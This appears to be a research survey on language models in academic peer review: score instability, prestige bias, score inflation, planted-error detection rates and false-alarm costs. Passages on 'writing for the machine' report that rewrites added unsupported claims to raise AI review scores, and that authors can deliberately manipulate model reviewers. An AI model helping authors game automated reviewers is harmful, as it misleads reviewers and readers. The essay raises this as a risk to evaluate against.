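REVAS cannot point out errors in the paper that a reviewer missed. At most, it might prompt a reviewer to reread a section to make a vague objection more precise. *Position on LLM-Assisted Peer Review* (Yun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tool that would also compare the draft review with the paper and point out evidence the reviewer had overlooked. This could catch more mistakes in reviews, but would require giving the tool a confidential manuscript.

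### When to show people the model's findings

Authors can fix a mistake most easily before submission. They also know their work best, and Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025) report in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* that STOC authors could readily separate the tool's useful findings from false ones. Later in 2026, NeurIPS and ICLR offered PAT on the same private terms. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues argue in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* that free access is also fairer, because it helps authors who could not otherwise use such a capable tool.

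Private feedback also has drawbacks. Jayaram and colleagues warn that it may remove the obvious faults from a weak paper and make its remaining problems harder to see. An author can dismiss a true finding without the reviewers ever hearing about it.

AAAI put the model's review beside the human ones. Its instructions let senior committee members and area chairs read this review immediately, but reviewers saw it only after filing their own. Like the Alignment journal's plan, this protected reviewers from anchoring on the model's review, and they could still revise their reviews later.

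The chairs had no such protection, because they saw the AI review when deciding which papers to reject in the first phase. Authors could respond only if their paper survived that phase, so a false criticism could contribute to a rejection before they had a chance to answer it, even though the AI review had no score. AAAI has kept this arrangement for its 2027 conference.

Yun and colleagues want the model to comment only after a reviewer has written a draft, because they worry that inexperienced reviewers who start from a model's draft will repeat its misunderstandings. They acknowledge that people may also accept feedback uncritically and lose skill over time, and hope to prevent this with training and by making every revision optional. But a tired reviewer can still accept optional suggestions without thinking. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* has a stricter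 safeguard, which requires reviewers who use a model to write or edit a review to also file their original assessment, written without it.

In an idealised case, it makes no difference whether authors see the findings before submission or reviewers see them after writing their own reviews. Suppose that people and the model find errors independently, and that reviewers read as carefully as they would without the tool. In the earlier notation, where $h$ is the reviewer's recall alone, $m$ the model's recall and $a$ the share of its true findings that people accept, both arrangements catch

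$$R = h + a \cdot m \cdot (1-h)$$

of the errors. With $h=0.3$, $m=0.6$ and $a=0.8$, this is about 64%. In practice, the better choice depends on whether authors or reviewers accept more of the true findings. Authors understand the paper better, but they have more reason to explain a problem away. Both arrangements also fail if reviewers relax because they know a model has checked the paper or soon will. Hiding the report until they finish prevents anchoring, but it cannot prevent that.

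### Whether reviewers caught more errors

The main objection to all this evidence is that user satisfaction does not show that more errors were caught. Authors cannot mark a tool down for missing a bug that nobody noticed, so a tool with poor recall can still get excellent ratings.

None of these deployments measured whether human reviewers caught more errors. AAAI gave every paper an AI review, so there was no comparison group. Authors chose whether to use PAT, so papers that went through it may differ from the rest in other ways. The REVAS figures cover only how reviewers wrote their reviews.

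PAT's supporters have the best reply, because authors reported many gaps in proofs that took more than an hour to fix, and a gap that takes that long is usually a real problem. PAT almost certainly removed some errors that would otherwise have reached reviewers. But nobody knows how many of these errors the reviewers would have found themselves, or whether they checked the improved papers less carefully.

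Trials at ICLR in 2025 and ICML in 2026 examined more directly how model help changes human reviews. NeurIPS has also designed a randomised experiment for its 2026 round, in which reviewers work without a model, with a model and little guidance, or with a model and structured guidance. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which group wrote them. The reviewers without a model provide the missing comparison group, but the chairs may rate a review highly because it looks thorough, even if it misses a serious error. Since the experiment includes only papers whose authors consent, the organisers could ask some authors to submit a version with a known error and count how many reviewers in each group find it.

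## The case for holding back until the tools are tested

Critics of automated reviewing think that conferences should run experiments like the one at NeurIPS before they rely on model reviews. In their May 2026 position paper, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not write paper reviews. They say any automated system must preserve the variety of opinion in a panel of experts and must not let authors raise their scores without improving the science. Even if a system met both conditions, it would still be unclear who is responsible for its mistakes and how much human oversight a conference should give up for speed.

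Baumann and colleagues accept AI help with tasks whose results people can verify quickly, such as finding invented references. They object to models making judgements that affect acceptance before anyone has tested how well the models make them. AAAI's pilot probably fails that standard, because chairs could read the model's reviews when deciding which papers to reject early.

### Reviews that resemble one another

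A second review is useful mainly when it makes a point that the first one doesn't. Baumann and colleagues measured how alike reviews are by turning each into a numerical embedding and calculating the similarity between embeddings, where 1 is the maximum. For 60 papers from ICLR 2026, the average similarity between reviews of the same paper was 0.811 for human reviews and 0.882 for model reviews. Reviews of different papers were also more alike when models wrote them, with a similarity of 0.553 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.646 for GPT-5.1, compared with 0.470 for human reviews.

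The effect was much smaller in real reviews. Across 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews, those that a detector labelled as fully AI-generated had a similarity of 0.486, against 0.467 for the rest. The experiment used a single prompt, which makes reviews more alike, whereas real reviewers presumably used many. Embeddings also mix style with substance, so two reviews that share stock phrases can score as similar even if they raise different problems. Kim, Yoon and colleagues counted the overlap between individual criticisms, which is better evidence that panels of models repeat themselves.

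A lack of variety could do most harm to papers that contradict the accepted view. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) explores this in a formal model, where an AI referee accepts every paper that agrees with its own answer and accepts dissenting papers with probability $r$. Let $s$ be the share of papers written with AI, which repeat the AI's answer, and $q$ the share of the other papers that are right. When the AI is wrong, the correct papers that get through make up $(1-s)qr$ of all submissions, and the wrong ones $s+(1-s)(1-q)$. Correct papers outnumber wrong ones only if

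$$s < 1-\frac{1}{q(1+r)}$$

If $q=0.7$ and the referee accepts every dissenting paper, the right answer prevails as long as AI writes less than about 29% of papers. If the referee accepts only 40% of dissenting papers, the wrong answer prevails even if AI writes none. However, in the model, the referee is equally likely to accept correct and incorrect dissenting papers. A referee that could check the evidence would do better.

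### Deference and writing for the machine

Keeping people on the panel may not preserve the variety of opinion. Baumann and colleagues worry that reviewers will defer to a model's suggestions, making human reviews converge too. They cite studies of data labelling and programming in which a model's output changed what people produced, but no experiment with reviewers. Only a small share of AAAI reviewers and chairs reported changing their evaluation, which is some evidence against wholesale deference, though people do not always notice what influences them. An earlier abstract of *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* also raises the risk that scientists will gradually lose the skill of evaluating research just as AI starts to produce more of it.

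Authors who know that a model will score their paper also have a reason to write for the model. When Baumann and colleagues had models rewrite the 60 papers without any new experiments, model reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10. The papers also became more alike. Some of the gain may reflect clearer writing, which human reviewers might have rewarded too, but most of the more substantial edits added interpretations that the results did not support. Authors can also manipulate model reviewers deliberately, which is another reason to keep untested scores out of acceptance decisions.

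### Scores that change on a second reading

A University of Auckland study from October 2026 measured how often models repeat their own scores. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that Zongrui Yang and colleagues generated nearly 14,000 reviews of 200 ICLR papers, reviewing each paper ten times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Sol, the steadiest model, gave the same score all ten times for only 56.5% of papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%.

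Requiring ten identical scores in a row is a strict test, though. A model that gives its usual score 94.5% of the time will do so ten times running only about 57% of the time (0.945^10), so GPT-6 Sol's result is what one would expect from a model that rarely departs from its usual score. The scores also stayed within one point for at least 91.5% of papers. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), the two steadiest of six AI reviewers changed their rating on a second review in 5% and 6% of cases. This much noise matters mainly for borderline papers.

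Replacing a model with a newer version has a far larger effect. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had 20 models review submissions to ICLR 2027. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, gave an accept rating to 62% of 183 randomly chosen papers. Opus 5.5, from September, did so for 10% of the same papers, and no paper moved from reject to accept. Two Gemini versions differed by about as much. On a smaller sample, the two Opus versions still differed by 79 percentage points when told that ICLR accepts about 30% of submissions. A conference that used such scores to flag weak papers could go from flagging a few submissions to flagging nearly all, only because the provider had updated the model.

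### Unstable scores and useful findings

The criticisms behind these scores may still be useful. Guo removed the scores from both Opus versions' reviews and had each version rate the critiques. Replacing the older version's critiques with the newer one's lowered the share of accept ratings by 35 percentage points, so much of the change came from what the reviews said about the papers. In a neutral rewrite, the newer critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the older ones. GPT-6.1 Sol checked these weaknesses against the text of 30 papers and found support for 83% of the newer version's and 87% of the older one's.

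The newer version therefore gave lower scores at least partly because it found more weaknesses, and most of them were probably real. A person would have to confirm this, because a model did the checking, and decide which of the 27 weaknesses matter. Four models noticed the same discrepancy in an award-winning ICML paper but rated the paper 4, 4, 3 and 2 out of 4. Guo concludes that models should point out possible problems and people should judge how much they matter.

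The way reviewers combine findings can also make their verdicts less stable than the findings themselves. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), models graded each submission of research by AI agents four times against checklists. Claude Opus 5.5 was consistent on 94.9% of the items in one checklist, but gave the same overall grade every time to only 57.7% of submissions. A submission had to pass every item at each stage, so one changed answer could reverse the verdict.

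### Inflated scores and uniform confidence

The main evidence of score inflation comes from older models. In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) gave papers with published conference reviews to nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On a ten-point scale, the models scored the papers 3 to 5 points higher than the human reviewers had. Their stated confidence was 8 to 9 out of 10 whether their scores were close to the human ones or far off, so an editor could not have used it to spot the unreliable reviews.

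The models did worst on weak papers. On papers that people had scored 3 or lower, the models were off by 4.5 to 6.2 points on average, compared with about 0.6 to 1 point on papers scored 7 or higher. Akella and colleagues call the models' accuracy on strong papers reasonable, but a program that gave every paper an 8 would produce much the same pattern.

Some current models still review papers generously. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, three of the six reviewers gave the same 150 papers average ratings between 7.7 and 8.4 and rated nearly all of them at least a weak accept. Other models are now very harsh. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four current models review 200 articles that had already passed peer review at journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of the reviews, with rates for individual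 models ranging from 17.5% to 100%.

Conferences can correct a model's average score fairly easily. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) tested increasingly strict prompts, including one that told the model to lower its first rating by about a point in most cases. Guo reports that such guidance cut the average gap to human scores from 1.46 points to 0.20. The correlation with human rankings rose only from 0.377 to 0.387, so the model became stricter without getting much better at telling strong papers from weak ones.

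### Preference for prestigious universities

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an author's university affects a model's rating of a paper. The researchers gave nine models 252 ICLR 2025 papers and changed only the author details, using eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities. Most ratings stayed the same, but when they differed, every model favoured the highly ranked universities more often. The table shows four of the models.

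| Model | Higher rating with the highly ranked university | Higher rating with the lower-ranked university | Same rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 26.9% | 7.6% | 65.4% |
| QwQ 32B | 21.9% | 9.7% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 15.6% | 6.9% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.0% | 0.9% | 95.1% |

*Comparisons on papers that ICLR had rejected, from Macharla Vasu and colleagues.*

Whole-number ratings can hide a slight preference, so Macharla Vasu and colleagues also calculated an average rating from the probabilities that a model assigned to each possible score. For Ministral 8B, the ratings of accepted papers tied 94.2% of the time, but the calculated averages favoured the highly ranked university in 68.6% of comparisons. Some models mentioned the university in their written reasoning, and one treated authors from Carnegie Mellon as a good sign.

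These models are small or old, and the study did not test human reviewers, who have biases of their own. Many conferences already hide authors' names, which removes the information that the models used here. But a model may still recognise a paper that has circulated publicly. Guo gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of 60 papers that ICLR had already decided on. The model named a first author for 27 and was right each time. It recognised two of 30 papers then under review, so hiding names should still work for most new submissions.

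### Human reviewers are inconsistent too

In 2014, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that if the conference had rerun the process, about half of the published papers would have been replaced by others. Across 46 conferences, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found that two reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *APRES* (2026) found that decisions based on different models' evaluations were more consistent with each other than those of human committees.

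Baumann and colleagues reply that different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out in a panel, whereas models trained on similar data may make the same ones. The benefit of averaging is easy to calculate. Let $\rho$ be the reliability of one reviewer's score, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between papers. The reliability of the average of $k$ reviewers is then

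$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) puts the reliability of a single ICLR 2025 reviewer at 0.327. Papers had an average of 4.05 reviewers, and averaging their scores raises the reliability to 0.663, but only if the reviewers' errors are independent. Averaging doesn't remove a bias the reviewers share, and that bias makes the scores look more reliable because the reviewers agree. The consistency of model reviewers is therefore a weak argument for replacing people with them.

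Disagreement with human reviewers is weak evidence against models, because people barely agree with one another. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between AI and human scores, but in Guo's ICLR 2027 data, one human's rating correlated at only 0.20 with the average of two others. On 99 of these submissions, Opus 5.5's ranking correlated at 0.44 with two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third human, though the 95% interval for the difference just includes zero.

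Baumann and colleagues also found that human scores predicted ICLR's acceptance decisions better than AI scores did. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the human scores reached 0.822 and the AI scores 0.710. But the chairs made those decisions after reading the reviews, and may have discounted any that looked machine-written. The human average was also usually based on more reviews, because only about one review in five was AI-generated.

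### What the critics want tested

Baumann and colleagues want conferences to show that a tool is accurate, resists manipulation and has an acceptable rate of false alarms. They also want conferences to disclose the prompts, the model versions and how they used the tool. They call for separate studies of how reviewers behave when they have a model's output. These demands are reasonable, but they don't include pass marks, so a conference can't tell how much evidence would be enough.

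The tests should also match the conditions of normal reviewing. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, points out that journals usually require authors to answer every criticism, and that no study has tested AI reviews under those conditions. He has seen AI generate more than 30 points on one paper. At AAAI, authors did not have to answer the AI review point by point, so they could ignore trivial criticisms that would take a journal author days to answer.

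Waiting for tested tools also has drawbacks. Unaided reviewers miss most planted errors, so a conference that holds back a useful tool lets through mistakes the tool would have caught. Guo notes that 22.5% of surveyed ICML 2026 reviewers under a no-AI rule admitted breaking it. Baumann and colleagues answer that they want well-tested tools, not a crackdown on individual reviewers. But until such tools exist, some reviewers will keep using untested ones in private. Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson (2025), in *The AI Review Lottery*, found that AI-assisted reviews had already raised scores and acceptance rates at ICLR 2024.

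Conferences can test AI reviews without letting them influence decisions. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, is doing this in 2026 by showing AI reviews only to authors, after they have responded to the human reviews. The authors then rate the AI reviews for accuracy and relevance.

### What better models would change

Better models should make fewer mistaken criticisms and score the same paper more consistently, and cosmetic rewrites may sway their scores less. Conferences can already reduce score inflation with a better prompt and prestige bias by hiding authors' names. None of these faults is a lasting reason to keep models out of reviewing.

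New models appear so quickly that a conference could finish testing one only after its successor had been released. Anthropic, for example, released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026. The conference would have to keep using the tested version or quickly retest each new one on a fixed set of papers that people had already judged. Newer models may also recognise more papers and authors from memory, which weakens anonymous review.

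People could also defer more to models as the models improve, because checking a tool that is usually right seems like a waste of time. If every conference adopted the same excellent model, authors would have more reason to tailor their papers to it, and its remaining blind spots would affect the whole field. Better models would also leave open the question of who is accountable.

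## How many errors model reviewers find

Whether models should replace or assist human reviewers depends partly on how many errors the models find. In the earlier example, a reviewer found 30% of errors alone but checked less carefully when given a model's report, so the model had to find at least 22% for the two together to match the reviewer alone. Published detection rates range from about 1% to 99%, and much of that variation comes from how researchers built their tests.

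### How a planted-error test works

To test model reviewers, researchers start with papers that are probably sound and too recent for the models to have seen in training. For the FLAWS test, Xi and colleagues used papers accepted at ICML 2025. A model listed each paper's central claims and then rewrote one or more passages so that a claim no longer held. The model reviewer received the altered PDF and returned up to ten suspect passages. A program and a judging model each compared these with the rewritten ones, and a match found by either one counted.

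This scoring differed from the human annotators' in only seven of 253 cases where the annotators agreed with each other. But it can give a reviewer credit for highlighting a faulty passage for the wrong reason. Scoring the overall verdict would be worse, because models as harsh as most of those Hamroun tested would reject many flawed papers without finding the flaw.

Very easy errors do not help to compare models, so Xi and colleagues filtered them out. In the last filtering step, they asked the model that had planted an error to find it again, and discarded the error if the model succeeded. GPT-5 found 726 of its own 1,358 errors (53%) this way. In the final test, it found 31% of its remaining errors. The conditions differed somewhat, since GPT-5 was told during filtering that the paper contained a broken claim. Still, the filter removes errors that a model like GPT-5 can find, which helps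 explain why the best overall score in FLAWS was only 39.1%, and why that score is a poor estimate of recall on ordinary errors.

The answer key also leaves out mistakes that were already in the paper. A reviewer gets no credit for finding one of those.

### One hundred errors in psychology papers

Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, using a list of 62 error types that ranged from wrong statistics to unjustified generalisation. The first errors were so easy to spot that the models soon found nearly all of them. Litvak then made the errors subtler, often by deleting text instead of changing it. The table shows some of the results from March and June 2026, including those for two commercial review tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3.

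| System | Errors found (of 100) | Findings across the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | subscription |

*Selected results from Litvak's test.*

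Systems that returned more findings generally caught more of the errors. GPT-5.5 without reasoning returned about 70 findings per paper, and nobody checked how many were right. The sample is also small, with a 95% interval for the best score of about 61% to 79%, so the order of systems with similar scores means little. Litvak checked only some of the planted errors by hand.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) got a very similar best score in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, across eight fields from econometrics to genomics. They tested OpenAIReview, an open-source system that reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of its definitions and claims. With GPT-5.5, it found 71.6% of the planted errors, compared with 59.8% for GPT-5.5 with a single prompt. Recall on faulty reasoning rose from 36.8% to 68.4%, probably because a reader often has to compare distant passages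 to notice such errors.

A more elaborate system can find fewer errors than a single prompt. The reviewing system "coarse", which assigns sections to separate agents and then filters their comments, found 12.8% of the errors with Grok 4.1 Fast. The same model found 31.4% with a single prompt.

### Missing information

Together, the systems in Litvak's test found 93 of the 100 errors. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. In one paper, Litvak removed the statements about preregistration (registering the plan for a study in advance) and the assurance that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions, and no system flagged their absence. Without these statements, a reader cannot rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked.

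A model can look for a contradiction by comparing two passages, but to find an omission it has to know what such a paper should contain and notice what is missing. Lack of knowledge of the field may not be the only obstacle. Litvak cites AbsenceBench, a test in which models did badly at identifying deleted text even when they had both the original and the edited document.

A miss is also harder to define. Many sound papers have no preregistration statement, so a reader of the edited paper cannot know that the original had one. A tool that asked about every absent statement would have caught this omission, but it would also have bothered many authors needlessly. A checklist of the statements a journal requires might catch several of the seven more easily, but Litvak did not test one.

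### From 30% to 99% in policy evaluation

The highest figure comes from Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026). Between January and April 2026, their project used AI to generate 1,000 economics papers on the effects of public policies, far too many for people to check. So they wrote CRED, a codebook of the errors such papers can contain, and measured how many of these errors different models detect.

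Recall, the share of errors found, rose quickly. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had found about 30% of the errors eighteen months earlier. The best models found about 83% by February 2026, and Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99% in July. The lowest cost of finding half the errors also fell about 90-fold within a year.

The 99% applies to papers with one error each. Recall falls when a paper contains several, although Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott have not yet run every new model on papers with two errors. Real papers often contain several errors. Bianchi and colleagues confirmed an average of more than four per paper. The CRED results suggest that a lone error is easier to find, but *Auditing AI peer reviewers* could not test this because every altered paper in it had several errors.

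Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision on an older model, Codex 5.5, so the 99% has no matching false-alarm rate. They do not claim that the codebook covers every error, and missing an error outside it would not lower the score.

The models' confidence scores are poorly calibrated. If a tool were right 90% of the time when it reported 90% confidence, a journal could automatically clear the cases with high confidence scores and send the rest to people. Without calibrated scores, even a tool that misses only 1% of errors gives no indication of which papers contain the errors it missed.

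### Results by type of error

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, got very different results in August with two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 ICLR 2026 submissions, making sure that each paper still contained the evidence against its errors. When the prompt asked for an ordinary review, the models found 12.1% of the errors. When it also told them to check the abstract against the results, and descriptions of figures against the figures, they found 22.2%.

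With the ordinary prompt and no figures, Pixtral caught 67% of invalid statistical claims, such as calling a result significant at p = 0.08. It caught 36% of the numbers in an abstract or introduction that contradicted the results, and none of the reversed trends. Qwen caught 28%, 1% and none of the same three error types. A reader can spot an invalid significance claim from a single sentence, but has to check the right table to notice a reversed trend. Giving the models the figures lowered recall. Half of the reviews written without the figures described them anyway.

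These models are too old to represent what a journal could use now. Small models trained specifically for reviewing did even worse in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. OpenReviewer-8B, trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found less than 2% of the errors. Its small size may explain much of that, but human reviews may also be poor training data for finding errors, since they point out so few.

### Planted and natural errors

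Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested one review system on planted and natural errors. They planted 1,164 contradictions in copies of 257 AI papers and ranked the contradictions by how closely each was connected to a main claim. The system ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and wrote four reviews per paper. In more than 70% of the papers where the error contradicted a main claim, at least one review caught it. The system generally caught a smaller share of the less central errors.

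The system did far worse on preprints that their authors had withdrawn because of a mistake. It identified the stated mistake in 16% of them, or 26% if similar criticisms are counted. Some of the planted contradictions may have been easy to spot because they read oddly. Human raters thought 34% of a sample of 50 did not fit the surrounding sentences.

But Teo and colleagues' comparison probably overstates the difference. The withdrawn papers were mostly theoretical mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine-learning papers, and some withdrawal notices were too vague to match with a specific criticism. Newer systems can also find natural errors. Google's PAT found 26 of the 29 in its test.

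*SoundnessBench* (2026) has a similar result for research proposals. GPT-5.4 approved 77% of 100 sound proposals, but only 1% of them after the researchers inserted severe flaws into their methods. It was still too lenient on proposals with subtler flaws that nobody had planted. Crude planted errors therefore tend to overstate a reviewer's ability, while a filter like the one in FLAWS understates it.

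### Bugs in code

Researchers can use real errors more easily for code, because projects keep a record of every bug that somebody fixed. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (October 2026) collected 1,000 code changes from 98 open-source projects. Developers had caught half of the bugs during review and the other half only after accepting the change. The model reviewers were agents, which can search files and run programs over many steps. Each agent received the whole project as it stood at the time and ranked its comments by severity.

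Claude Opus 5's top five comments identified 71.9% of the bugs, at a cost of about $3 per change. Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The second figure is strong evidence for using models as assistants, because it measures what a model can add to a human review.

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. This is the half that people caught plus 64.2% of the other half:

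$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.642 = 0.821$$

The calculation assumes that people would review just as carefully with the agent's comments in front of them. The sample also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet, so both people and agents probably miss more than these figures suggest.

Scores fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further changes from two large company repositories. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, and this difference explained about a fifth of the drop. The models may also have seen some of the open-source fixes in training, but they could not have seen the private code. Even Opus 5 spent less than a tenth of its steps running code.

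Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, used harder cases, 90 patches (code changes) that AI agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later recheck. In November, three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers.

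| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

*Share of the 55 wrong patches that each model accepted, from Shen and colleagues.*

The best setting therefore rejected only 55% of the wrong patches, although Opus 5.5 is newer than the models that Yang and colleagues tested. Selection probably explains much of the low rate, because every patch had already passed a set of tests that removed the more obvious bugs, much as the filter did in FLAWS. The models also had to accept or reject each patch, whereas Yang and colleagues counted a bug as found if any of five comments mentioned it.

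Some of the accepted patches may not have been wrong. For 32 of the 55 patches, the original bug report may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks, and every model accepted these patches more often than the few that clearly broke a requirement. Opus 5.5's memory of the official fixes also complicates the results. Given only the bug reports, it reproduced 67% of the fixes' changed lines that the reports did not already contain. Its reviews that drew on this memory accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% for its other reviews. Remembering the fix apparently didn't help, though those patches may have been harder.

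A mediocre reviewer can still be worth using if it rarely rejects good work. Opus 5.5 rejected only two of the 35 correct patches at each setting. Shen and colleagues calculate that if one in six incoming patches is wrong, reviewing them at high effort raises the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83.3% to 91.2%.

### Why one test gives 99% and another 12%

The choice of model and prompt can account for most of the 87-percentage-point difference between Alharbi's 12.1% and the 99% for CRED. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* gave three models the same papers with two prompts. One was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the other had 978 lines of instructions on checking mathematics, numbers, citations and general problems. On the same set of errors in the machine-learning papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the short prompt found 11.1% and GPT-5.5 with the long prompt found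 81.1%, a difference of 70 percentage points.

The long prompt helped weaker models most. On the astrophysics papers, it raised Gemini's recall from 11.9% to 37.3%, but GPT-5.5's only from 60.5% to 61.3%. Part of the benefit probably comes from telling the model which kinds of error to look for, as Alharbi's extra instruction did. A test with such a prompt measures a targeted check, which may find fewer of the errors that nobody thought to list.

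Models don't always use tools that could help them find errors. The same study ran Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with permission to run Python and download cited papers. With the one-sentence prompt, it wrote no scripts and found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors. With the long prompt, it wrote 21 scripts and found 61.0%, but never opened a cited paper. Skepthical, a system built by the study's team, has to read the cited papers. It found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, where the models seem to have learned the literature better.

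Access to the work itself can matter even more. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model could send test cases to programs that predict patients' outcomes and examine the answers. It found the planted flaw in 23 of 24 faulty programs. A fixed script found all 24, so the flaws were easy to find by querying the programs, though someone who read only the paper might have seen no sign of them. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test by Luo and colleagues in which audits for hidden flaws in AI-run studies were 53.7% accurate from the manuscript alone (close to guessing) and 81.5% accurate with files from the research process.

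| Test | Design choice that most affects the score | Model | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott | One error per paper, from a fixed codebook | Codex 5.6 Sol | 99% |
| *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* | Reviewer can query the faulty program | A language model | 96% of runs |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, machine learning | Long prompt that describes the checks | GPT-5.5 | 81.1% |
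| Yang and colleagues | Real bugs, with access to the whole project | Claude Opus 5 | 71.9% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | System reads passage by passage | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% |
| Litvak | Many errors consist of deleted text | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| Shen and colleagues | Every patch has already passed ordinary tests | Claude Opus 5.5 | 55% |
| Xi and colleagues | Filter removes errors the planting model can find | GPT-5 | 39.1% |
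| Teo and colleagues, withdrawn papers | Natural errors, mostly outside the system's field | Claude Sonnet 4 | 16–26% |
| Alharbi | Ordinary review prompt and older models | Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large | 12.1% |

*Test design and recall. For Shen and colleagues, the figure is the share of wrong patches rejected at high effort.*

The best current models therefore score well above the 22% break-even point, even on tests designed to be difficult. They also find a larger share of planted errors than human reviewers did in the journal trials, where the reviewers found a quarter to a third. But the people and the models reviewed different papers with different errors, so these tests do not show how much better a model is than a human expert, or which errors it misses that the expert would catch.

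### What a decisive test would look like

A better test would use errors that were discovered only after the models' training ended, along with planted errors, including omissions, that specialists had checked. Some papers would contain one error, some several, and some no known errors. The model reviewers would not be told which kinds of error to expect, and could return only a limited number of findings. Some would receive only the PDF, and others would also receive the code and data. Human experts would review the same papers, half of them with a model's report, so the test would also measure how people use the report.

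The results would then need weighting, because the mix of errors in a test may differ from the mix in real papers. Litvak suggests using a tool's recall on planted errors to estimate how many real ones exist. Suppose a tool finds $n_k$ real errors of type $k$ in a sample of papers, and its recall on planted errors of that type is $r_k$. The papers should then contain about $n_k/r_k$ errors of that type, so the tool's overall recall is about

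$$\frac{\sum_k n_k}{\sum_k n_k/r_k}$$

For example, a tool with a recall of 90% for numerical errors and 10% for omissions might find nine numerical errors and two omissions in a set of papers. The papers would then contain about ten numerical errors and 20 omissions, so the tool would have found 11 of about 30 errors, or 37%. On a test with equal numbers of both types, its overall recall would have been 50%.

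This works only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones of the same type. It also fails for any type of error the tool never finds, like the seven omissions in Litvak's test. Specialists would have to search a sample of papers thoroughly themselves to estimate how common such errors are.

The test would also have to be large. A model that finds 99 of 100 errors could still have a true recall of about 95%, in which case it would miss errors five times as often as it did in the test.

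## False alarms and the time they cost human checkers

A model that finds nearly every error can still leave people worse off, because they have to spend time checking every finding, including the false alarms. The share of findings that are false alarms depends partly on how common errors are.

Suppose a journal runs a model on 1,000 submissions, and 10% of them have a serious flaw. The model raises an alert on 80% of the flawed papers, but also on 20% of the sound ones. That makes 80 true alerts from the 100 flawed papers and 180 false alerts from the 900 sound ones, so the precision is 80/260, or 31%. If an editor needs half an hour to check an alert, the 260 alerts take 130 hours, or about 1.6 hours for each flawed paper found.

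In general, let $\pi$ be the share of papers with a serious flaw, $r$ the model's recall, $f$ the share of sound papers on which it raises a false alarm, and $t$ the time needed to check an alert. The checking time per flaw found is then

$$T = t\left(1+\frac{(1-\pi)f}{\pi r}\right)$$

In the example, perfect recall would only reduce the time from 1.6 hours to 1.4, while halving the false alarms would reduce it to 1.1. A change in the share of flawed papers can have a much larger effect:

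| Papers with a serious flaw | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Hours per flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% | 0.6 |
| 30% | 240 | 140 | 63% | 0.8 |
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 31% | 1.6 |
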